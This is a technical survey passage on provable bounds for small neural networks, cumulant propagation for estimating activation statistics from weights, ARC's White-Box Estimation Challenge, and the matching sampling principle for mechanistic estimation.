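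A still shorter proof must avoid going through all triples. The sub-cubic proofs do this by using the fact that the network attends much more to larger numbers. If the other numbers are far enough below the largest, they get little attention, so assuming the worst-case contribution from all of them weakens the bound only slightly. The proofs count many inputs where another number is closer to the largest as failures. They also take the worst case of the direct contribution d(q) separately from the worst case of the other terms.

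Adding the worst cases of separate terms can give a much looser bound than necessary. Suppose two terms are y and −y, each plus a small amount, and y ranges from 0 to 100. Their sum is always close to 0, but their separate minimums add up to about −100, because y is taken to be 0 in one term and 100 in the other. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this looseness by first moving the average part of one term into the other. For the basic sub-cubic proof, this raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

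| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the error in the scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of the sub-cubic proof. The operation counts barely differ in the last three rows because the networks are so small. The error bound that takes less compute would save much more in a network with more channels.

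Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer lists, of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%. The true accuracy, which they could only estimate by sampling, is about 99.5%.

### Small errors that a proof has to add up

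The simplified attention scores show why the bounds loosen. They form a 64 × 64 table, the product of four weight matrices. One pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, dominates this table. Its singular value is about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next largest. A proof can compute this pattern and a few other simple ones exactly with little compute, but it must bound the remainder without multiplying out the four matrices.

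In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the remainder changes the difference between two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. Before the usual scaling, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so this error is harmless. The proved bounds depend heavily on the method:

| Method | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply them in two pairs, then combine the largest differences within rows | 5.67 |
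| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Combine the largest differences one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 |

An error of 97 is as large as the score difference between numbers about 14 apart. With that bound, the proof cannot rule out that the network pays more attention to 40 than to 50. Moving from the pairwise method to the one-matrix-at-a-time method lowered the proved accuracy of the same network from 63.5% to 29.3%.

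Each entry of such a product is a sum of many small terms. Suppose there are a thousand terms, each of size 0.01. If all have the same sign, the total has size 10. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the size of the total is typically about √1000 × 0.01, or 0.3, and exceeds 1.5 with a probability of at most 3 in 100,000. But the signs in a trained network are fixed, so we cannot simply assume in a proof that they are random and independent. We can add up the terms, which is the long calculation the proof was meant to avoid, or we can use the worst-case bound of 10.

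Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless errors" and consider it a main obstacle to short proofs. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, even a perfect understanding of the algorithm would leave errors that only a long computation can bound. More layers make this worse, for the same reason that worst-case stretching factors multiply with depth.

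### Proofs for modular addition and groups

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers with a ReLU MLP of width 512. These networks take two numbers a and b and output the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Earlier work had described what the MLP computes but not how.

Yip and colleagues found that the neurons fall into a few groups, each with its own frequency k. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, neuron i computes ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) and contributes to the answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φᵢ), where the angle φᵢ differs from neuron to neuron. The angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

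∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles used to approximate an integral as the area under a curve.

This picture gives a short proof. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle's width and position limit its error. Adding up these limits bounds the total error for every a, b and c at once, in time proportional to the number of neurons. For the four frequencies of the main network, the proved bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the true error was 3% to 5%. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no fast way to prove by how much.

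They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Of the 358 combinations of network and frequency in those 100, 82% had a true error below 10%. The median proved error for these was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. These figures measure how well the MLP approximates the integral, not the network's accuracy. A computer can check all 3,481 pairs of inputs almost instantly, so the proofs are useful mainly as tests of the explanation.

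Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. The 120 rearrangements give 14,400 input pairs (x, y), and the correct answer for each pair is the product xy. The logit of an answer z depends approximately only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z is correct.

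The proof first builds an idealized network in which this symmetry is exact. This network's logits for every pair are the same 120 numbers in a different order, so the correct answer always leads by the same margin. The proof then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. For any pair where the difference is too small to erase the margin, the real network must also be correct.

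This method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than brute force. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either of two earlier explanations of the same kind of network.

### Formal checks on language models

Guarantees for language models have so far been narrower. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study GPT-2 and several newer models. Researchers often interpret such models through stand-ins, using sparse autoencoders for the residual stream and transcoders for MLP blocks. Ladner and Althoff prove bounds on how far a stand-in can differ from the original when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms.

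In layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved bound on the difference for the autoencoder was typically below 1 in every channel, about as large as the changes that rewording caused in the model itself. In later layers, both the proved bounds and the differences found by deliberate attacks were larger, so loose proofs were not the only reason the bounds grew. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proved bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after rewording.

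These guarantees hold for inputs near one sentence, not for an average over inputs. They also apply to each layer separately, because current verifiers cannot carry a set of possible inputs through the full model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses similar verifiers to find circuits, small parts of a network that provably reproduce its behaviour over a continuous range of inputs.

Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a proof, so they can rule out mathematical mistakes. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to verify theorems about what a one-layer attention-only transformer can compute. A human expert still checks that each formal statement has the intended meaning. The theorems describe the architecture and do not extend to large trained models. For trained networks, there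 is also a gap between exact arithmetic and a computer's rounded arithmetic, which Gross and colleagues consider manageable but leave to future work.

### Testing explanations and certifying models

Many researchers value short proofs mainly as a strict test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for judging whether an explanation of a network is accurate and simple, and AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, presents them as a benchmark for interpretability. A false explanation can make the bound poor but not false, because the program must return a valid bound whatever explanation it receives.

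However, a poor bound does not show that the explanation is wrong. The integral explanation of modular addition fits the main network to within 5%, yet the proof could guarantee only 48% to 70%. Gross and colleagues also found that, within one type of proof, networks that fitted the explanation better tended to have tighter bounds. But across types, the proofs that relied most on the explanation had the loosest bounds, because they also skipped the most computation.

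Short proofs look much less promising as a way to certify models. The cubic proof allows a failure rate of up to 4.7%, about 60 times the true rate, even though the network has fewer than 10,000 weights and the correct answer is easy to define. Random sampling would give a much tighter bound at 95% confidence, for a network of any size. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach can scale, and argue that the main difficulty is understanding large models. But better understanding would not remove the structureless errors. For those errors, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which would give up the guarantee.

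## Estimating moments from the weights without running the network

Cumulant propagation deals only with typical cases and gives no guarantee for any individual network. The algorithm takes a network's weights, computes approximate cumulants of the activations layer by layer, and returns an estimate of the mean output without running the network. For wide random MLPs with only a few layers, it can be far more accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute, but this advantage disappears as depth grows.

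### The presumption of independence

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the underlying idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y], and we revise the estimate when someone points out a connection.

Number theorists have long reasoned this way. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If the primality of m and of m + 2 were independent, there would be about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 2. But if m is odd, so is m + 2, and whether m is divisible by 3, 5 or another small prime also affects whether m + 2 is. Correcting for these dependencies raises the estimate to about 8,250, compared with the true count of 8,169.

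The presumption treats every cumulant we have not computed as zero. If we know only the means, we presume ordinary independence. If we also know the covariances, we presume only that the variables have no dependence beyond the dependence between pairs. For example, let X and Y be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. All the means and covariances are zero, so the presumption gives E[XYZ] = 0, although XYZ is always 1. Computing the third cumulant, which is 1, corrects the estimate.

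An estimate of this kind can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, where a single cause activates 20 features together, assuming independence gives a probability that is too small by a factor of 10³⁸.

According to the Alignment Research Center, an appendix of the 2022 paper already contained cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits, which combine their inputs by addition and multiplication. Wu and colleagues adapted the method to MLPs in May 2026 and analysed how its error depends on width.

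### How large the cumulants are

Wu and colleagues consider MLPs of width n without biases, with independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n and standard Gaussian inputs. The weights are known and fixed, so the cumulants are taken over the random inputs only. The algorithm drops nearly all cumulants above a maximum order K, which the user chooses. The resulting error depends on how large the dropped cumulants are.

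In a wide random network, a pre-activation cumulant of order r typically has size n^(−(r−1)/2). Means are of order 1, covariances of order 1/√n, third cumulants of order 1/n and fourth cumulants of order n^(−3/2). These sizes come from the linear step. For example, one contribution to a third cumulant is the sum of WᵢₚWⱼₚWₖₚ κ[aₚ, aₚ, aₚ] over the n neurons p of the previous layer. Each term is of order n^(−3/2) and has a random sign, so the terms partly cancel and their sum is of order √n · n^(−3/2) = 1/n.

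Cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times are larger by a factor of √n. The variance κ[zᵢ, zᵢ] is of order 1, and κ[zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ, zⱼ] is of order 1/n. The weights enter these cumulants as squares, which are never negative, so the terms don't cancel.

### Through the linear step and the ReLU

The linear step uses the multilinearity of cumulants and is exact given its input cumulants. It applies the weight matrix to one index at a time, which takes on the order of n^(r+1) operations for cumulants of order r.

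For the ReLU step, Wu and colleagues expand each activation in Hermite polynomials, using a Gaussian with that neuron's own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write s = Φ(μ/σ) for the neuron's average slope and c = φ(μ/σ)/σ for its average curvature, which comes entirely from the kink. For different neurons 1, 2 and 3, and leaving aside the larger fourth cumulants, the main terms are

Cov(a₁, a₂) ≈ s₁s₂ κ[z₁, z₂] + ½ c₁s₂ κ[z₁, z₁, z₂] + ½ s₁c₂ κ[z₁, z₂, z₂] + ½ c₁c₂ κ[z₁, z₂]²

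κ[a₁, a₂, a₃] ≈ s₁s₂s₃ κ[z₁, z₂, z₃] + c₁s₂s₃ κ[z₁, z₂] κ[z₁, z₃] + s₁c₂s₃ κ[z₁, z₂] κ[z₂, z₃] + s₁s₂c₃ κ[z₁, z₃] κ[z₂, z₃].

In the last line, κ[z₁, z₂, z₃] is zero if the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian, but the products of covariances remain, so the activations can still have a nonzero third cumulant. For three pre-activations with mean 0, variance 1 and pairwise correlation 1/16, which is 1/√n at width n = 256, these products give the activations a third cumulant of about 0.0012. Products of two covariances are of order 1/n, like the third cumulants, so the algorithm has to keep both.

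The general formula has one term per diagram. A diagram gives each neuron some number k of legs, one for each degree of its Hermite polynomial, and sorts all the legs into groups. Each group contributes the cumulant of the neurons whose legs it contains, and each neuron contributes its k-th Hermite coefficient divided by k!. The formula includes only connected diagrams, meaning those whose groups link all the neurons together. It also excludes any diagram with a group that consists of just one or two legs from a single neuron, because the Hermite coefficients already include the effect of that neuron's mean and variance. For a single neuron, the formula reduces to the series from the closure problem.

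### Two repairs for repeated neurons

Cutting off this series works when all the neurons are different, because diagrams with more groups contain more small factors, but it fails when the same neuron appears twice. With only the first term, the estimated standard deviation of the next layer's pre-activations is 14% too low. For a neuron whose pre-activation has mean zero, the estimated mean activation is also 14% too low. Making the network wider does not reduce these errors.

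Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the square of an activation as another function of the same pre-activation, with its own Hermite expansion. Cumulants with repeated neurons then follow from cumulants with distinct ones:

Var(a₁) = E[a₁²] − E[a₁]²

κ[a₁, a₁, a₂] = Cov(a₁², a₂) − 2 E[a₁] Cov(a₁, a₂).

They call cumulants of powers of distinct activations power cumulants. For ReLU, closed formulas give all the Hermite coefficients.

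When K is odd, a further repair is necessary. The first order that the algorithm drops, K + 1, is then even, so it includes the cumulants that are larger by √n. Fortunately, the next random weight matrix averages over them. To leading order,

κ[zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ, zⱼ] ≈ (2/n)² Σ κ[aₚ, aₚ, a_q, a_q], summed over p and q,

for any two different neurons i and j, so it is enough to track this sum as a single number, called the full trace. For activations with mean zero, the sum plus twice the sum of all squared covariances equals the variance of the activation vector's squared length. The trace thus reflects how much the overall size of the activations varies between inputs. With weights that are not random, the individual terms could matter too.

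For K = 1, the trace is the sum of the variances. This version, called mean propagation, is short enough to give in full. It starts with a mean of 0 for every input and an average variance v of 1. At each hidden layer, it then does the following:

1. Multiply the vector of means by the weight matrix.
2. Set the variance of each pre-activation to v times the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights.
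3. Compute the mean and second moment of each activation with the exact formulas for a Gaussian pre-activation.
4. Set v to the average variance of the activations.

Multiplying the final means by the output weights gives the estimate. The K = 2 version is a form of covariance propagation that computes the variances exactly and uses only the first term of the series for the other covariances.

When Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm without the two repairs, its squared error no longer shrank as the width increased, and it did worse than sampling at every order they tried.

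### The factorized form

Most of the computation goes into multiplying the arrays of third and fourth cumulants by weight matrices. When K is at least 3, Wu and colleagues store the arrays in a compressed form with about n^(K−1) numbers instead of n^K. This makes the algorithm about n times faster without changing the result.

The formula for κ[a₁, a₂, a₃] shows why compression is possible. The products of covariances have n³ entries, but an n × n covariance matrix and two numbers per neuron determine them all. After the next linear step, they take the form

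Σ PᵢₚQⱼₚRₖₚ, summed over p,

where P, Q and R are n × n matrices. Later linear steps multiply these three matrices by the weights, and the leading part of each ReLU step rescales their rows, so the form survives. However, each ReLU adds a new group of such products. The number of groups grows with depth, so the total work grows like L² instead of L.

The table converts the main terms of Wu and colleagues' operation counts into an equivalent number of runs of the network, for 4 hidden layers of width 256.

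| Maximum order K | Distinct cumulants of order K per layer | Cost in runs, basic | Cost in runs, factorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 2 | same |
| 2 | 32,896 | 730 | same |
| 3 | 2.8 million | 87,000 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 183 million | 14 million | 3.2 million |

### What the two theorems guarantee

Both theorems fix the number of hidden layers L and a polynomial non-linear function for each layer. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The error tolerance ε may depend on n but must lie between 0 and 1 and shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

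The first theorem shows that, for every output, the basic algorithm estimates the mean over standard Gaussian inputs with a squared error of O(ε²), averaged over the weights, as n goes to infinity. The algorithm runs in O(n²/ε²) time. The second theorem shows that the factorized form reduces this time to O(n/ε²) under the added condition ε² = O(1/n²).

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. The theorems' bounds cover the least favourable tolerance ε, where the basic algorithm only matches sampling and the factorized algorithm is faster by a factor of n. The proof chooses K as the smallest whole number with n^(−K) ≤ ε², and the basic algorithm then takes about n^(K+1) operations. Suppose n is 1,000 and ε² is just below 10⁻⁶, so K is 3. Ignoring constants, sampling and the basic algorithm both take about 10¹² operations, and the factorized algorithm takes 10⁹. At ε² = 10⁻⁹,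 K is still 3, so the two algorithms take as many operations as before, but sampling takes 10¹⁵.

The central step of the proof is to show that sums of products of cumulants grow at most in proportion to n when the indices link all the factors. For instance, there are about n² squared covariances, each of order 1/n, and about n³ squared third cumulants, each of order 1/n², so both sums are of order n. Wu and colleagues prove the bound layer by layer, averaging over one random weight matrix at a time, and then show that the errors in the estimated cumulants stay small enough. To cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, the proof would also have to control the infinite tail of its Hermite series. Wu and colleagues believe this is possible with more work.

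By Markov's inequality, a small average error implies a small error on most networks, but it does not guarantee one on any particular network. Wu and colleagues do not give the constant in O(ε²), so the theorems do not bound the share of networks with large errors at any specific width, such as 256. The algorithm gives no warning when it runs on one of those networks, or on a network whose weights are not random. One can check an estimate by sampling, but checking it to within ε takes about 1/ε² runs of the network, which is the computation the method was meant to avoid.

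### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, using five random seeds. They divided the squared error by the variance of a single output. N samples then have an error of exactly 1/N, so each result can be converted to an equivalent number of samples.

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized versions had an error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of operations. With 4 hidden layers, their error was about 10 to 100 times smaller. With 8, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

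In networks with 4 hidden layers, the squared error shrank like n^(−K) at large widths, as the theorems predict for polynomials. At small widths the method performed poorly, and a higher K could make it worse. Results were similar for ReLU, GELU and tanh networks.

The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not time. On B200 graphics processors, the method still beat sampling for networks with 2 hidden layers, but it often took longer for deeper networks. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to unoptimized code.

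A more basic weakness is that the error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the relative squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the depth and n is the width, and at width 256 the measured error grew roughly as L^K. The relative squared error of sampling does not increase with depth.

### A test on rare events

To test the method on small probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 if its input exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. The mean output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. The networks had 4 hidden layers of width 256, counting the threshold as the last, and the experiment used 205 random seeds. The factorized algorithm with K = 3 took about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

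With that many samples, plain sampling does worse than guessing zero at probabilities below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller, and it remained the best of the methods tested down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

Two of the other methods used samples to measure the low cumulants at the threshold and then extrapolated. The one that used only the mean and variance gave clearly worse estimates than the one that also used the third cumulant. Cumulant propagation was better than both, so it computed the third cumulants more accurately than sampling did.

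The first terms of the Hermite series show why the third cumulant helps and why the method eventually fails. For an input with mean 0, variance 1 and skewness γ, the probability of exceeding a threshold t is approximately

1 − Φ(t) + (γ/6)(t² − 1) φ(t).

At t = 3, a skewness of 0.1 raises the estimate by 44%, from 0.00135 to 0.00194. At t = 5, the correction is about twice the Gaussian value, so a skewness of −0.1 makes the estimated probability negative. The series is no longer reliable this far into the tail, and a probability of one in a billion lies even further out.

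### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition to improve on these results. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Center acknowledges that its methods break down as depth grows, but it expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

Entrants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the mean of every activation. According to AIcrowd, the score depends on the squared error in the last layer and improves when a program uses less of the computing budget. The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of width 256, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to 32 layers. Sampling is allowed, and the Phase 1 budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹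 operations was enough for about 65,000 runs of the network.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The more detailed evidence comes from entrants' write-ups, which are not peer-reviewed.

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, describes one of the better sampling entries, which used a fixed set of input directions instead of random ones. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so the length of the input can be averaged exactly and only the direction needs samples. On 50 public networks, this entry scored 4.2 times better than the contest's plain sampling baseline.

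### Pepper's measurements

*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an attempt to win Phase 1 without sampling. The entry tracks the means, the second moments and the third cumulants of the form κ[zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ], then adds corrections learned from 499,000 random networks. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, wrote the paper's text and ran some of the tests.

The entry used as many operations as 6,130 runs of the network and had a squared error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with 6,130 inputs had an error of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 3.9 times smaller. Pepper found that one learned component used 61% of the entry's operations and had almost no effect. Removing it reduced the entry's disadvantage to a factor of 1.35. Compared with a sampler that skips neurons that never fire, the disadvantage was a factor of 7.9 with the component and 2.5 without it.

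Carrying the full set of third cumulants through all 32 layers would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the budget. The slice took only 1.5% of the budget but was much less accurate. In the deeper layers, it explained about 50% of the variance of the true values, compared with 93% when Pepper computed the slice from all the third cumulants.

Pepper also tested this type of method with the true means and second moments supplied at every layer. This reduced the error to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is 4.7 times better than quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of operations. Supplying only the true means hardly changed the error, and supplying only the true second moments reduced it only to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. No practical correction that Pepper tried came close to the error achieved with both.

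### Why depth favours sampling

Sampling works unusually well in deep ReLU networks of this kind. As we saw, their outputs for unrelated inputs become highly correlated, so after 32 layers most of a neuron's output is the same for every input. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports one contestant's calibration, which puts the variance of a single sample at about 0.04, while the mean squared activation is about 1. The squared error of the average over N samples is then about 0.04/N.

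Covariance propagation without any learned part had an error of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ in Pepper's tests. Plain sampling reaches this error with about 690 samples, and covariance propagation takes roughly as much computation as 520 runs, so the two are about equal at that small budget. Sampling can keep improving by using the rest of the budget, but covariance propagation can improve only by moving to the next order, which takes too much computation.

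An earlier forum post, *A technique census of Phase 1*, collects contestants' explanations for the error. Most of the error is in the means. In one contestant's test, the error was 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ with true means and propagated variances, and 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ with propagated means and true variances. According to another contestant, errors in the means accumulate because each of the 32 layers adds a small error and passes on earlier ones at about their original size.

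Scaling the estimates by a constant removes part of the accumulated error. One contestant found that multiplying all the final estimates from covariance propagation by 0.992 reduced the squared error about threefold. At this depth, that worked as well as tracking all the third cumulants, with 1/500 of the computation. Nobody has derived the factor from theory. For activations with a mean square of about 1, an error of 0.8% contributes about 6 × 10⁻⁵ to the squared error, which is comparable to the whole error of covariance propagation.

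Higher orders did not solve the problem. The same post reports that the gain from third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. Successive doublings of the depth multiplied the third-order error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8, whereas the conjecture of Wu and colleagues predicts a factor of about 8 per doubling. The last factor suggests that a depth of 32 is too large for the formula at this width. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

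One team compressed the fourth cumulants. According to jamesrahenry, the method regenerates these cumulants at every layer from at most four patterns of joint variation. At depth 32, its squared error was 77% lower than that of the factorized third-order algorithm. It was also 48% lower than that of the fourth-order one, with about 1/200 of the computation. Its error was still 7.9 times that of a good quasi-Monte Carlo method on the same 30 networks.

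### Combining the two approaches

An estimate from the weights can also make sampling more accurate. Suppose we know the mean of Y, an activation in an early layer, and want the mean of X, an output. If the sampled average of Y is too high, the sampled average of X is probably off too, and we can correct it by subtracting a multiple of the error in Y. Statisticians call Y a control variate. If ρ is the correlation between X and Y, using the best multiple scales the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ².

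*A technique census of Phase 1* mentions a contestant who used layer 6 activations as controls, calculated their means analytically, and reduced the variance by a factor of 2.4 on new networks. Controls in the first layer did not help, because by layer 32 the output has little correlation with them. Activations in deeper layers correlate more strongly with the output, but their analytic means are less accurate. Any error in those means biases the final estimate, and more samples cannot remove that bias.

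### Phase 2

For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 layers of width 1,024, with the stated aim of making methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The budget of 2⁴¹ operations again allows about 65,000 runs of the network. The ratio of depth to width falls from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the 4-layer networks of width 256 where Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100.

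By their operation counts, the factorized third-order version of their algorithm would need about four times the Phase 2 budget, while covariance propagation would need only about 5% of it. A successful entry that doesn't use sampling would therefore need a way to represent third-order effects with less computation.

AIcrowd set the submission deadline for 17 October 2026. When it opened Phase 2, it was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks to decide the prizes, so the scores and errors here come from the public networks and the contestants' own tests.

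## From random weights to learned weights

Cumulant propagation can drop high-order cumulants because they are small in wide networks with random weights. But training can produce a combination of weights in which a high-order cumulant matters more than all the low-order ones.

Take a very wide tanh layer with random weights and standard Gaussian inputs, followed by trained output weights and a final ReLU. Training can bring the last pre-activation close to

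z = (G³ − 3G)/√6,

where G is the projection of the input onto one direction. This z has mean 0, variance 1 and skewness 0, just like a standard Gaussian. An algorithm that knows only these three cumulants estimates the mean output as 0.399, but the true mean is 0.308. Adding the fourth cumulant makes matters worse. The excess kurtosis of z is 90, and the next term of the Hermite series lowers the estimate to −1.10, although a ReLU output is never negative. Someone who knew that z is a cubic function of one Gaussian could get the exact mean from a one-dimensional integral.

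### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges its methods by whether they do at least as well as random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this standard into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle.

Let M be an architecture and θ its weights. The network computes a number M(c, x) from two strings of random bits, a context c and an input x, and we want its average over x for a given c. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator, Est, with the following property. For all weights θ there is a piece of advice π, at most proportional in length to θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

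1. Est takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error satisfies E_c[(Est(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].
3. Est is "mechanistic".

The right side of the inequality is the squared error of plain sampling with 1/ε² runs. The context c keeps the advice π from simply containing the answer, because short advice has no room for the answers to all contexts. The error is averaged over contexts because c might encode an arbitrary program, and advice that cannot depend on c does not help with the worst such program.

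ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but a 2026 overview by one ARC researcher gives a working rule that a mechanistic estimator never assumes unseen inputs behave like seen ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with n input bits suggests a mean output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the mean as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it uses the known outputs for those hundred inputs and the original estimate of 0 for the rest. It may choose the hundred inputs at random, as long as it does not generalize from them.

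The principle only requires a mechanistic estimator to match sampling, because some networks leave little room for improvement. Suppose the output depends on just 10 of the input bits, in a way that looks random, and there is time for 512 runs. A mechanistic estimator can check 512 of the 1,024 cases and guess 1/2 for the others. Its squared error is about a quarter of that of sampling, a modest improvement.

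Structure can make the difference much larger. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. An estimator that uses the independence needs only a few million runs to get a rough value, while plain sampling needs about 10¹⁸. ARC therefore hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on the worst networks would far outperform sampling on trained ones, though this is not part of the conjecture.

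Taken literally, the principle also covers more sophisticated samplers. A network combined with an importance sampler is itself a function of random bits, so one can treat the combination as a new architecture, which a mechanistic estimator should also match.

### Random products

When all the weights are random, there is no learned structure for the advice to describe. ARC treats these cases as the base on which it must build any method for trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, from 2026, studies averages over x of products

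F(c₁, x) F(c₂, x) ⋯ F(cₖ, x),

where F is a simple function and the cᵢ are random. Its algorithms are deduction–projection estimators, which alternate between two steps. The deduction step carries out one stage of the computation exactly, and the projection step simplifies the result so that it does not grow exponentially. Cumulant propagation follows the same pattern, with layers as the stages.

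One example is the probability that a random vector x has a non-negative inner product with each of k random vectors in n dimensions. The algorithm starts with the constant function 1. It multiplies by the indicator of the first condition, replaces the product with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, and moves to the next condition. The estimate is the mean of the last polynomial. To compete with 1/ε² samples, d must be the largest whole number with nᵈ ≤ 1/ε², so 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions correspond to degree 2. Ordinary linear regression would find each polynomial in about 1/ε⁴ operations, which is too slow. Using Hermite polynomials reduces this to about 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

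For ten vectors in 100 dimensions, treating the conditions as independent gives a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The vectors have pairwise correlations of about 0.1, which typically shift the probability by around 40%. Sampling with 10,000 draws would produce about ten hits and have a typical error of about 32%. The correlations are worth computing because the shift they cause is larger than this error.

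The projection step should keep the part of the current function that matters most for the remaining factors. The product f of the remaining factors is not yet known, but its distribution is, so one can compute the kernel E[f(x)f(x′)] and its eigenfunctions. The algorithm projects the current function onto the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue left out limits the mean squared error.

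ARC also applied this method to counting the satisfying assignments of a random formula with three conditions per clause, which is the random version of the problem that makes exact means hard to compute. It then applied the method to the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, which is the determinant with every sign made positive. The algorithms match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on the original problem and on counting assignments, but they fall further behind on permanents. They rely on F and the distributions being highly symmetric. A separate method takes a small step away from fully random instances by allowing some Boolean functions whose coefficients have random signs but arbitrary sizes.

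### Advice about how the weights arose

For trained weights, the simplest advice lists which third- or higher-order cumulants the algorithm should track. More ambitious advice describes how training selected the weights, so that any detail in them that the description leaves out looks random.

For example, the large gradient step that breaks Gaussian equivalence adds a multiple aᵢ of one shared vector v to the weights of each neuron i. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons has about a million weights, but v and the aᵢ together contain only 2,048 numbers. An algorithm that receives them as advice can hold v·x fixed, treat the rest of the weights as random, and average over the single variable v·x at the end. A longer training run changes the weights in many more ways, and nobody has a general method for separating what was learned from what can be treated as random.

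The idea generalizes to compression. A very short program can describe the weights of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without training data. The program contains the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed, but running it means repeating the training. ARC therefore considers efficient compressions, which rebuild the weights in time proportional to their number. ARC hopes that any weights that cannot be compressed much in this way behave like random ones, so that an estimator for random weights would work on them. An estimator for trained weights would then take the compressed description as its input and treat it as random.

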